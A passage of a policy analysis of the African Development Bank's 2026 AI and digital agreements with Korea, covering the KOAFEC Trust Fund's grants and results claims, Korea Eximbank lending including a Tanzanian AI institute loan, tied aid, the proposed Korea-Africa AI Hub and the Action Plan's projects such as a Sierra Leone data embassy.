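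The fullest public account of how the Bank awards such grants is in Puetz and Gutman (2013), in *Trust Fund Management at the African Development Bank*, an independent evaluation of 28 funds that included KOAFEC's. The Bank has since revised its trust fund policy, so some details may be out of date. At the time, a grant went through roughly these steps:

1. The Bank called for proposals, and its staff had three weeks to submit them. Task managers, the staff who run projects, wrote the proposals, so a ministry needed one of them to take up its idea.
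2. The Bank's partnerships unit organised the vetting of the proposals.
3. The Bank was supposed to approve grants below $100,000 by itself. Larger ones went to the donor, in this case Korea, which had three weeks to reply.
4. The Bank or the recipient hired consultants and carried out the work.

The third step caused the most trouble. Some donors took more than a month to reply, and some had not given the Bank authority over even the small grants. Puetz and Gutman recommended that donors hand over all approvals after a fund's first year or two, but the Bank's management agreed only to seek a higher threshold.

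Getting from approval to spending can take longer still. At the African Water Facility, another of the Bank's funds, approved projects took 7.5 months on average to come into effect and another 5.7 months to receive their first payment. The KOAFEC Trust Fund may be quicker, since it mostly gives small grants for advice. But if it took as long, a grant approved on the day Fall and Ko signed the letter would make its first payment more than a third of the way through the three-year term.

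Trust funds mostly pay for studies, analysis, training and consultants. Korea's has supported technical assistance and the sharing of Korea's development experience, according to Out-Law News' *South Korea commits to new investment funding for projects in Africa*. It had financed 203 projects by the end of 2022, so even if the Bank had spent all $108 million by then, the average per project would be only about $530,000. That would pay for a feasibility study or several courses, but it is less than half the average cost of one dataset on the NIA data portal.

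### What the fund's figures show

The Bank's figures for the KOAFEC Trust Fund at 31 May 2026 are:

- $132.82 million in contributions from Korea
- about $50 million of that for technical assistance and project preparation
- more than 40 investment operations and programmes that this work helped to finance, worth over $6 billion
- at least $4 billion in financing mobilised

The Bank did not account for the remaining roughly $83 million. Some of it presumably went to other activities, such as support for start-ups, and some may still be unspent. NIA's projects could use any unspent money immediately.

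Investment of $6 billion would be $120 for each dollar of the $50 million in grants, and investment of $4 billion would be $80. These ratios are high mostly because the grants pay for feasibility studies, which normally cost a tiny fraction of the projects they examine. A $500,000 study for a $60 million power line gives a ratio of 120 to 1 whether or not the study influenced the decision to build.

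To show that the grants caused the investment, the Bank would need to know what would have happened without them. A government that had already decided to build the line might have paid for the study itself or found another donor. The Bank also chooses which projects to prepare, and it has good reason to choose those that already look likely to get a loan. If several organisations paid for parts of the preparation, each could count the whole $60 million as its own achievement.

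The ratios can also undervalue good work. If a study leads a ministry not to build a data centre it cannot power, the study mobilises no money but could save the country tens of millions of dollars.

It is unclear what the $6 billion consists of. According to the release on the NIA letter, the grants helped to finance operations worth that much. According to a Bank text from the week before the conference, which eTrade for all republished, the grants "catalysed an investment pipeline", which can include projects that never get funding. The $4 billion is also unclear. In its release on the KAIST letter, the Bank called it "additional funding" (allAfrica), which could mean that it comes on top of the $6 billion, but it could equally be the part of the $6 billion that came from other lenders.

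The Bank also credits the fund with supporting more than 1,300 start-ups and entrepreneurs and contributing to more than 5,000 jobs. About four jobs for each start-up or entrepreneur is plausible, but "contributing to" could include jobs that would exist without the fund.

A fair test would compare projects that received a preparation grant with similar ones that did not. The Bank may well have enough rejected proposals for this comparison, because Puetz and Gutman found a fairly high rejection rate in some cases. If most of the rejected proposals became funded projects anyway, the grants made little difference to investment.

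### Independent evaluation

No independent evaluation of the KOAFEC Trust Fund's results appears to be public. Puetz and Gutman examined how the Bank ran its trust funds but deliberately did not assess what the funds achieved. They interviewed Bank staff and board members but no recipients. Members of the board's committee on development effectiveness complained that the evaluation had not looked at impact.

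The evaluation was fairly positive about procedure. Donors had complained that the trust funds spent money too slowly. Puetz and Gutman found that during 2011 the Bank paid out 40 percent of the approved but unspent money in funds with a single donor country, compared with 15 to 18 percent for its ordinary investment lending. They concluded that the funds' poor reputation came mainly from unrealistic promises at the start and from a few troubled funds.

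By the end of 2011, Korea had transferred $27.5 million to the Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (KOAFEC) fund. The Bank had approved projects worth $15.0 million and paid out $10.7 million.

| By the end of 2011 | KOAFEC Trust Fund | All single-donor funds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contributions approved for projects | 55% | 75% |
| Share of approved money paid out | 71% | 72% |

So the Bank spent Korean money at a normal pace once it had approved a project, but it had found projects for a smaller share of the money. That may only be because Korea had paid in a large sum shortly before the count, and the figures are fifteen years old. Still, they suggest that a shortage of good proposals can delay a fund's work as much as a shortage of money, and NIA could help with proposals.

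The evaluation also found that trust fund projects took a lot of task managers' time. The Bank gave the managers no extra resources for this work, so they tended to put loans first. It charged donors a fee of at least 5 percent, which usually did not cover its costs. Unless this has changed, an officer who takes on a $300,000 project with NIA will do it on top of work that the Bank values more.

A more recent evaluation, of the Asian Development Bank's trust funds, also reached mixed conclusions. *Independent evaluation calls for stronger oversight of ADB trust funds* reports that the funds added significant value between 2015 and 2024, especially by supporting innovation and climate work, but that coordination and monitoring had serious gaps. This is only indirect evidence about the KOAFEC fund, so the African Development Bank should commission an equivalent study before it uses the 120-to-1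 figure to ask Korea for more money.

### The Korea Eximbank memorandum

On 9 September 2026, Ould Tah and Hwang Ki-yeon, the president of Korea Eximbank, signed a five-year memorandum on financing projects together. It replaces a 2005 framework, the Bank reported in allAfrica's *African Development Bank and Korea's Export-Import Bank Strengthen Partnership* (2026). The two lenders plan to identify and assess projects jointly and finance them with loans, guarantees and equity. A guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not, and equity is a share in a company.

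The memorandum's list of fields includes AI, digital technology and the infrastructure they need, along with critical minerals, transport, urban development, green infrastructure, supply chains and trade guarantees. A data exchange will therefore compete for funding with railways and mineral processing plants, which are usually bigger and easier for a lender to understand.

The Bank's announcement contains no sum of money and no list of projects. Ould Tah said the priority was now to turn the framework into a "concrete portfolio", so presumably none existed yet. The memorandum is weaker in this respect than the 2021 energy framework, which came with a figure of $600 million.

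Even so, it is probably the best route to a large project under the NIA letter. If both terms run from the signing, the memorandum lasts until September 2031, two years longer than the letter, so the lenders could still take up an idea that NIA helped to prepare in 2029. The Bank has not said it will use the two documents together. It could do so most simply by having Fall's department send NIA's most promising proposals to the staff who deal with Korea Eximbank.

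The lenders can use joint co-financing, in which they pay for the same contracts under one set of rules, or parallel co-financing, in which each pays for separate contracts under its own rules. Under parallel co-financing, the Bank might pay for a data centre's building after an open tender while Korea Eximbank pays for the servers on its own conditions.

### The loan to Tanzania

The EDCF has already financed one AI project in Africa, its first anywhere. The project is an institute in Dodoma, Tanzania's capital, that will teach AI and other digital skills. Korea approved a concessional loan of $170 million for it in August 2026, according to *South Korea Lends Tanzania $170m for AI Institute* (Whitehead, 2026).

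도 (2026) reported in *수출입은행, 아프리카 10개국과 고위급 면담⋯디지털 협력 강화* that Korea Eximbank and Tanzania agreed at the KOAFEC conference to complete the pending loan agreement without delay. They signed it in Dar es Salaam on 3 November for $167.4 million, or about 441 billion Tanzanian shillings, according to Lameck (2026) in *Tanzania moves to establish DTI College to advance digital technology profession*. The $170 million was probably a rounded figure.

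At the signing, Dong-Hoon Lee of Korea Eximbank said that discussions on approval had begun in April, about seven months earlier. The project itself took about two years to go from pledge to signature. Daily News' *TZ, Korea fasttrack development projects* (2026) lists a "Smart ICT College in Dodoma", almost certainly the same institute, among projects that Korea pledged during a visit by Tanzania's president in 2024. Tanzania had expected it to be the first of the pledged projects to start.

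Other EDCF projects have taken several years to reach the start of work, according to Tanzania's finance minister, Khamis Mussa Omar, who complained in Seoul about slow feasibility studies and engineering designs. His remarks appear in The Citizen's *Tanzania, South Korea seek stronger economic ties with $2.5 billion commitment*. The institute accounts for less than 7 percent of that commitment. The KOAFEC Trust Fund pays for such preparation, so a few well-chosen grants could perhaps speed up EDCF loans as well as the Bank's own.

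The published reports call the loan concessional but omit the interest rate, the repayment period and any grace period, which determine how good a deal it is. For example, if Tanzania paid 1 percent interest where another lender would have charged 6 percent, it would save about $8 million in the first full year. But if the debt is in dollars and the dollar rose 10 percent against the shilling, the debt would grow by about 44 billion shillings.

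Tanzania must also contribute some of its own money. Natu El-Maamry Mwamba, the senior official at its treasury, said the finance ministry would provide this "counterpart funding", but the report does not give the amount. The loan is for the institute's buildings, laboratories and equipment, so Tanzania will presumably have to pay the teachers for decades.

This loan is larger than everything Korea has paid into the KOAFEC Trust Fund since 2007. Tanzania has to repay it, so the comparison overstates its value, but the larger sums are still in loans like this one. The reports don't mention any role for the African Development Bank or NIA in the project. An African government that wants a Korean-funded AI institute can therefore ask Korea directly, although it may still want NIA's advice on what to teach.

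### Whether the money serves Korean firms

Aid is "tied" when the recipient has to spend it on goods and services from the donor's country. Critics object that tying reduces the number of bidders and so tends to raise prices. If tying raised prices by 10 percent, about $15 million of the Tanzanian loan would go toward covering the increase.

Korea Eximbank is open about its commercial aims. During the conference, Hwang Ki-yeon met the vice-president of Botswana and finance ministers from nine other African countries, and they discussed how Korean companies could take part in EDCF projects. He said the bank's role was to turn cooperation between governments into projects and then "connect those projects to business opportunities for Korean companies overseas" (Lee, 2026, *Korea Eximbank steps up financial diplomacy with 10 African nations*). Two Korean makers of AI chips, FuriosaAI and Rebellions,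 presented their products at an investment briefing the bank held the same week.

Hwang Ki-yeon gave a similar reason for the memorandum with the African Development Bank, saying that work with development banks would support Korean companies' expansion abroad (Lee, 2026, *Korea Eximbank taps Africa's AI, minerals, infrastructure markets*). The agreement should give those companies more chances to join large infrastructure and supply chain projects in Africa, according to *Korea Eximbank expands Africa financing in AI, critical minerals* (Choi, 2026).

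These statements show the motive but not the cost to borrowers. The most useful figure for judging that cost would be the share of EDCF loans that require Korean suppliers, but Korea Eximbank's September statements, as the press reported them, do not include it. It is also unclear from the reports on the Tanzanian loan whether Korean companies must build or equip the institute. Tanzania's government could clarify this by publishing the loan agreement.

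There are reasonable replies to the criticism. A tied loan can still be a good deal if it is cheap enough. At the interest rates in the illustration above, Tanzania would recover the extra $15 million in about two years. Some African governments also want Korean companies. Tanzania's ICT minister, Angellah Kairuki, used the conference to invite them to invest in data centres, 5G networks and fibre. Helping exporters is also an export bank's job. This is a problem only when a borrower cannot compare the offer it receives with others.

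When money goes through the African Development Bank, Korean companies may bid for the work, but Korea should not be able to reserve it for them. The Bank placed the KOAFEC Trust Fund under a 2006 reform of its donor funds that called for untied money. Trust fund projects also follow the same procurement rules as the Bank's loans.

The Bank may not have fully applied the reform. In 2013 its management listed the end of tied trust funds among its achievements, but Puetz and Gutman wrote in the same report that untying had made too little progress, particularly in single-donor funds. They did not name the funds, so their criticism may not apply to Korea's.

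Procurement rules also cannot remove every advantage Korean companies may have. If NIA's engineers write the specification for a data exchange, they will draw on the systems they know, and a Korean company could then win an open tender because its product fits best. The Bank could reduce this risk at little cost by having an engineer with no link to Korea review the specification before the tender.

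The Bank wrote that NIA would "contribute" its expertise, which could mean that Korea pays for NIA's staff or that NIA expects a fee from the project. If the fee came from an untied fund, the Bank would presumably have to let other advisers compete for the work or explain why only NIA could do it. The two institutions should settle this before the first grant, because a ministry will want to know whether it is hiring NIA as a consultant or getting its advice for free.

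## The other Korea-Africa AI agreements of September 2026

The NIA letter was one of at least seven documents on cooperation between Korea and Africa that the Bank signed or helped to adopt in Seoul, almost certainly all on 9 September 2026. The other six could each add something to NIA's work:

- the Action Plan for 2027 and 2028: projects in named countries
- the Joint Declaration: political support from Korea and the African governments
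- the letter with KAIST: researchers and longer courses
- the letter on the Korea-Africa AI Hub: a permanent platform for projects
- a general letter with Korea's finance minister: possibly more money for the KOAFEC Trust Fund
- the Korea Eximbank memorandum: loans for large projects

The agreements could fit together well. For the smart city platform in Kigali that is part of the Action Plan, for example, the trust fund could pay for a study, NIA could advise the city's agencies on sharing data, KAIST could train the engineers, and the Bank and Korea Eximbank could lend money for the equipment. The Bank has not described any such sequence, and of its summaries of the agreements, only the one on NIA's letter mentions NIA.

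### The Korea-Africa AI Hub

Sidi Ould Tah, the Bank's president, and Koo Yun-cheol, then Korea's finance minister, signed the letter to set up the hub. In its release on allAfrica, the Bank described a long-term platform where governments, lenders, universities, research centres and companies would work on AI and digital projects for Africa. The hub's main tasks are to add AI to projects the Bank finances, share knowledge between Korean and African partners, and find investments in infrastructure and innovative companies.

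The first task could have the largest effect, because the Bank already lends for water, power, transport and farming. A loan for a city's water pipes could include software that finds leaks from pressure readings, for a small fraction of the pipes' cost. But staff whose job is to add AI to projects may recommend it where better meters would save more water, so the Bank's project managers should be free to reject their suggestions.

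Korean public and private institutions will fund the hub, but the Bank did not name them or say how much they will contribute. A company that helps pay for the hub may expect the hub's staff to recommend its products. Publishing the list of contributors would be an easy first safeguard.

The partners expect to base the hub in Korea, close to Korean engineers and investors but far from the ministries it is meant to help. Seoul is nine hours ahead of Abidjan, so their working days barely overlap. According to allAfrica, Ould Tah said at the opening of the conference that Africa must be able to "build, govern, adapt and deploy its own solutions". A hub in Korea does not fit that aim well unless Africans hold many of its posts or it opens an office on the continent.

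The Bank and Korea plan to review progress over the next two years and may then widen the hub's mandate. If the two years run from the signing, the review period ends in September 2028, a year before the NIA letter expires.

Ould Tah and Koo also signed a more general letter on the same day, according to allAfrica's *Africa-Korea* (2026). It is meant to strengthen the KOAFEC Trust Fund and increase cooperation through the EDCF. It also covers applied research, digital skills and training for public decision-makers, which overlap with the NIA and KAIST letters. The two letters differ enough in content that they are unlikely to be one document. It remains conceivable because the Bank published a separate release on each and did not mention either letter in the release on the other.

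### The Inter-American Development Bank's hub

Almost a year earlier, Korea agreed to set up a similar hub with the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to Latin America and the Caribbean. That hub's progress is the best guide to how quickly the African one might develop.

Koo and the IDB's president, Ilan Goldfajn, signed a letter of intent in Seoul on 27 October 2025. They followed it with a memorandum on 16 April 2026 and agreed to pursue an AI cooperation office in Korea by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Proposing G20-Level Cooperation for Supply Chain Stability and Economic Recovery* (2026). Financial News' *Koo Yun-cheol* (2026) also gives 2027 as the planned opening year.

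If the African hub moved at the same pace, the partners would sign a memorandum around the end of February 2027 and open an office between late 2027 and late 2028. The hub might have been open for less than a year when the two-year review period ends. NIA would have ten months to two years to work with the hub before its own letter expires.

The IDB's hub had a clearer budget from the start than the Korea-Africa AI Hub, which has no published figure for grants or private financing. The IDB announced $20 million in new Korean grants for technology and innovation, part of which would help launch its hub. The same package included a $300 million facility with Korea Eximbank to finance private projects.

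The two sides also described the purpose of the IDB's hub differently. In The Korea Times' *IDB Group to set up AI hub in Seoul* (2025), Goldfajn presented it as a link between Korean technology and Latin America's development needs. Korea's finance ministry wrote in *DPM Koo Meets with IDB President Ilan Goldfajn* (2025) that the hub would support Korean companies entering the Latin American market. The hub could serve both purposes. Almost everything known about the African hub, however, comes from the Bank, and the ministry may well have the same commercial aim for it.

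Korea is making similar arrangements with other development banks, and the African one is at the earliest stage:

- The World Bank's centre opened in Songdo, near Seoul, in December 2025.
- The Asian Development Bank signed a memorandum for a centre in May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). On 11 November it signed a trust fund agreement with Korea to support the centre's operation and AI projects, as 오 (2026) reported in *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원*.
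- The IDB has its memorandum and a promise of grants.
- The African Development Bank has a letter of intent.

Korea wants to connect these centres. In May 2026 it launched a plan for a "Global AI Hub" with nine international organisations, most of them part of the United Nations. Five development banks took part, but not the African Development Bank, according to Digital Today's *South Korea declares global AI hub vision with nine international organisations*. Koo proposed that the international organisations would help identify needs and test AI systems, and the banks would help finance larger projects.

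By October the number of banks had risen to six, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). Lee Hyoung-il, who had replaced Koo as finance minister, said in a speech that Korea was working with them on a hub to bring together their AI centres. The newspaper names only the World Bank, but the sixth is probably the African Development Bank, which had signed its letter in the meantime. Lee's speech suggests that the policy has continued under the new minister.

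A shared hub could save each bank from preparing its own courses and guides. It could also increase competition for NIA's experts, since governments in Asia and Latin America might ask for them too.

### The KAIST letter

KAIST's letter is so similar to NIA's that the Bank will have to decide which partner does what. Ousmane Fall signed both letters for the Bank. Seung Hun Han, dean of KAIST's Graduate School of Global Digital Innovation, signed for the university, according to the Bank's release on allAfrica.

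| | NIA letter | KAIST letter | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Three years | Three years | Yes |
| Datasets | Creating AI-ready datasets | Research and development on AI datasets | Yes |
| Policy | Data governance | Policy research, studies and strategic advice | Yes |
| Training | Public-sector managers and engineers | Officials, researchers and technical experts | Yes |
| Shared systems | Digital public infrastructure | Not in the Bank's summary | No |
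| Construction | Possible roll-out of digital infrastructure | Not in the Bank's summary | No |
| Events | Not in the Bank's summary | Technical workshops and policy dialogues | No |

The overlap need not be wasteful. NIA has run a national data programme and KAIST trains researchers, so for a Yoruba speech dataset, NIA could check and release the files while KAIST studied how well a model recognises tone. They could also divide the training, with NIA teaching managers and KAIST teaching engineers. The danger is that both will offer the same kind of policy advice to the same ministry, because advice is the cheapest thing for either to provide.

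KAIST (2025) had already announced a three-year, roughly $980,000 project with the World Bank on youth employment and social protection in Rwanda, Kenya and Tanzania. The partners plan to build digital social registers, which are records of poor households. Togo lacked such a record in 2020.

The budget is roughly $109,000 per country per year, which will pay for research, workshops and perhaps a pilot, but hardly for a national register. Still, this project has a budget and three named countries, and neither of Fall's two letters appears to have either. A different KAIST school leads the project, so Han's staff may not have worked with those governments, but they could ask their colleagues for introductions. Two of the three countries, Rwanda and Kenya, also have digital projects in the Action Plan.

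### The Joint Declaration

The Joint Declaration sets out what Korea, the African governments at the conference and the Bank want from AI. The participants promised to raise more public and private money for infrastructure, but the Bank's summary on allAfrica doesn't give an amount. Three other promises are relevant to NIA's work.

The partners will support AI models that reflect African languages and cultures, which is the promise closest to the NIA letter's plans for datasets. Africans speak well over a thousand languages, so the partners will have to choose which to support, and the Bank's summary does not name any. Funding languages with tens of millions of speakers would reach the most users per dollar, but speakers of small languages have fewer alternatives because companies have little reason to serve them.

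The participants also agreed to support modular data centres suited to local conditions. A modular data centre consists of factory-built units, often the size of a shipping container, with their own servers, cooling and power equipment. A country can start with one unit and add more as demand grows, which is safer than building a large centre that may stand half empty. But each unit needs steady electricity, and a small centre usually costs more per server than a large one.

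The third promise is to promote "safe and responsible" AI. The Bank did not explain the phrase, which could cover anything from privacy to cyberattacks. In a telemedicine project, it could mean that doctors test a diagnostic tool on local patients before relying on it, and that someone records its mistakes. NIA could help ministries write such requirements into contracts, without which the promise will not stop a ministry from buying a bad system.

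Koo also presented Korea's own roadmap at the conference. Its centrepiece is the "K-AI Package", which combines data centres, energy, connectivity and AI applications for fields such as farming and health. A package could spare a small ministry from having to make parts from several suppliers work together, but it could also leave the ministry dependent on one country's companies for every part. Koo said Korea would support countries in line with their own priorities, and the Bank reported that the countries remain free to work with other partners. Governments should therefore ask for a separate price for each part.

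### The Action Plan for 2027 and 2028

The Action Plan contains thirteen initiatives in five areas. The Bank's summary describes ten:

- a regional "Data Embassy" in Sierra Leone
- computing credits for African AI start-ups
- a smart city platform in Kigali, Rwanda
- an urban digital governance project in Kenya
- an AI talent accelerator in The Gambia
- AI for Africa's state auditors, led by an agency in Egypt
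- telemedicine in Central Africa
- digital farming systems in Zimbabwe and Angola
- a Digital Water Academy in Egypt
- electricity and digital infrastructure in Zambia and Rwanda

If the two items that each cover a pair of countries count as two initiatives each, the total is twelve, so at least one is missing. The five areas are also unclear. In another release on allAfrica, the Bank listed the plan's subjects as digital transformation and AI, energy, infrastructure, trade, private sector development and human capital, which makes six unless two of them count as one area.

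#### The data embassy

A data embassy is a set of servers in one country that holds another country's government data. The two governments agree that the data stays under the law of the country that owns it, much as an embassy is protected from the host country's police. Estonia keeps backups of important state records in Luxembourg on these terms.

In West Africa, for example, Liberia and Sierra Leone could sign an agreement that Sierra Leone's police and courts cannot seize Liberian data. Liberia would encrypt copies of its civil register and tax records, send them to a data centre in Sierra Leone and keep the keys at home. Its staff would update the copies every night and, if a fire destroyed the servers in Monrovia, use them to restore the records. Korea learned the value of such backups from the Daejeon fire.

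Sierra Leone had promoted the idea before the KOAFEC conference within the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), whose ICT ministers endorsed it and whose heads of state approved it. In November 2026 the Bank announced a $750,000 grant from the KOAFEC Trust Fund for a feasibility assessment and preparatory work, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Backs Sierra Leone's Bid to Host Regional Data Embassy* (2026).

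The grant is about 40 percent larger than the fund's average project up to 2022. It came ten weeks after the conference, so the Bank and Sierra Leone had probably prepared the application earlier. This is a good sign for the Action Plan, because it suggests at least one of its projects began with a government that wanted it.

The assessment is supposed to find out whether Sierra Leone can host the data embassy, so the grant does not settle whether it will. Construction will therefore almost certainly not start in December 2026, the target in the Bank's AI study.

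The assessment should treat backups and AI computing as separate projects. ECOWAS wants safe storage for important records. Abdul Kamara, an acting vice-president of the Bank, also linked the scheme to building "Africa's AI computing capacity within the region". Backups need strong legal protection and good network links but fairly little electricity, while AI computing needs expensive GPUs and a great deal of power. If the partners plan them as one centre, a power shortage could delay the backups, which countries could use much sooner.

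The legal protection also depends on politics. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the agreement should specify how a departing country gets its data back. A future government in Sierra Leone might also ignore the agreement. Encryption would still keep the records secret, but officials could switch off the servers, so each country would need another copy at home.

A data embassy also does little to satisfy people who object to foreign hosting on principle. Milagrosa Obono Angüe, Equatorial Guinea's deputy finance minister, complained at the conference that 80 percent of Africa's data is hosted abroad and that Africa pays a lot for it. The data embassy would also be abroad for every country except Sierra Leone, though the money spent on hosting would stay in the region.

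#### Credits, cities and talent

Computing credits let a start-up rent computers instead of buying them. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, a $10,000 credit pays for one GPU for about 139 days, or eight GPUs for 17 days. That is enough to adapt an existing speech model to a new language but far too little to train a large model from scratch.

At the conference, Korea announced a "K-AI Cloud Voucher" for African start-ups, which is probably the same programme or a closely related one. The name suggests start-ups would use Korean cloud services. They would benefit from checking how easily they can move their data and software elsewhere when the credit runs out. University researchers, who also lack computing power, may not qualify for a programme aimed at start-ups.

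A smart city platform collects data from many city services in one system. In Kigali it might combine bus locations, traffic signals, water pressure and reports of broken street lights, so that engineers can send a repair team before a small fault gets worse. The water utility and the transport authority first have to agree on data formats, access and responsibility for errors. This is harder than building the software, and it is the kind of work NIA does. If the platform includes cameras, Rwanda will also need limits on how long officials keep the footage and who can search it for a particular person.

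The talent accelerator in The Gambia would presumably combine intensive training with mentoring or work on real projects, although the Bank gave no details. The country is small and may struggle to employ the graduates, many of whom could take jobs abroad. The Gambia also recently passed a data protection law, and the new regulator will need staff who understand AI. Reserving some places for the regulator and ministries would give at least some graduates a reason to stay.

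### NIA's part and the lack of a coordinator

None of the Bank's summaries of the Action Plan, the declaration, the hub or the KAIST letter names NIA as an implementer. This is weak evidence that NIA has no role, because the Action Plan itself may list the institution responsible for each project. But outsiders cannot yet attribute any project to NIA.

Kigali and Kenya look like the best places for NIA to start, because both projects involve public data and NIA has already opened Information Access Centres in Rwanda and Kenya. NIA also has a centre in Egypt, and could draw on the recent critical audit of its own datasets to help the auditing project there. It had no centre in Sierra Leone or The Gambia by 2023, but it could advise on backups without one.

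No public document appears to put anyone in charge of all seven agreements. At the Bank, Fall's department holds the NIA and KAIST letters, the president signed three of the other documents, and Kamara, who is responsible for regional development, announced the grant to Sierra Leone. In Korea, the finance ministry leads on the hub, and the science ministry oversees NIA's dataset programme. The Bank's executive directors review the Action Plan, but they are too senior to notice when two Korean teams are about to visit the same ministry.

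The Bank could easily fix this with a shared list of the thirteen initiatives that names one person at the Bank and one in Korea responsible for each. Fall would be well placed to maintain it because he already deals with both technical partners. The list would also show which projects have no Korean expert and which have too many.

Apart from the grant to Sierra Leone, little has happened in public since September. Korea and Tanzania signed their loan for an AI institute in November, but that project predates the conference. ECOWAS scheduled technical consultations on the data embassy for late November. As of early December, neither the Bank nor Korea appears to have announced a budget, a director or an address for the Korea-Africa AI Hub, or a first activity under the KAIST letter.
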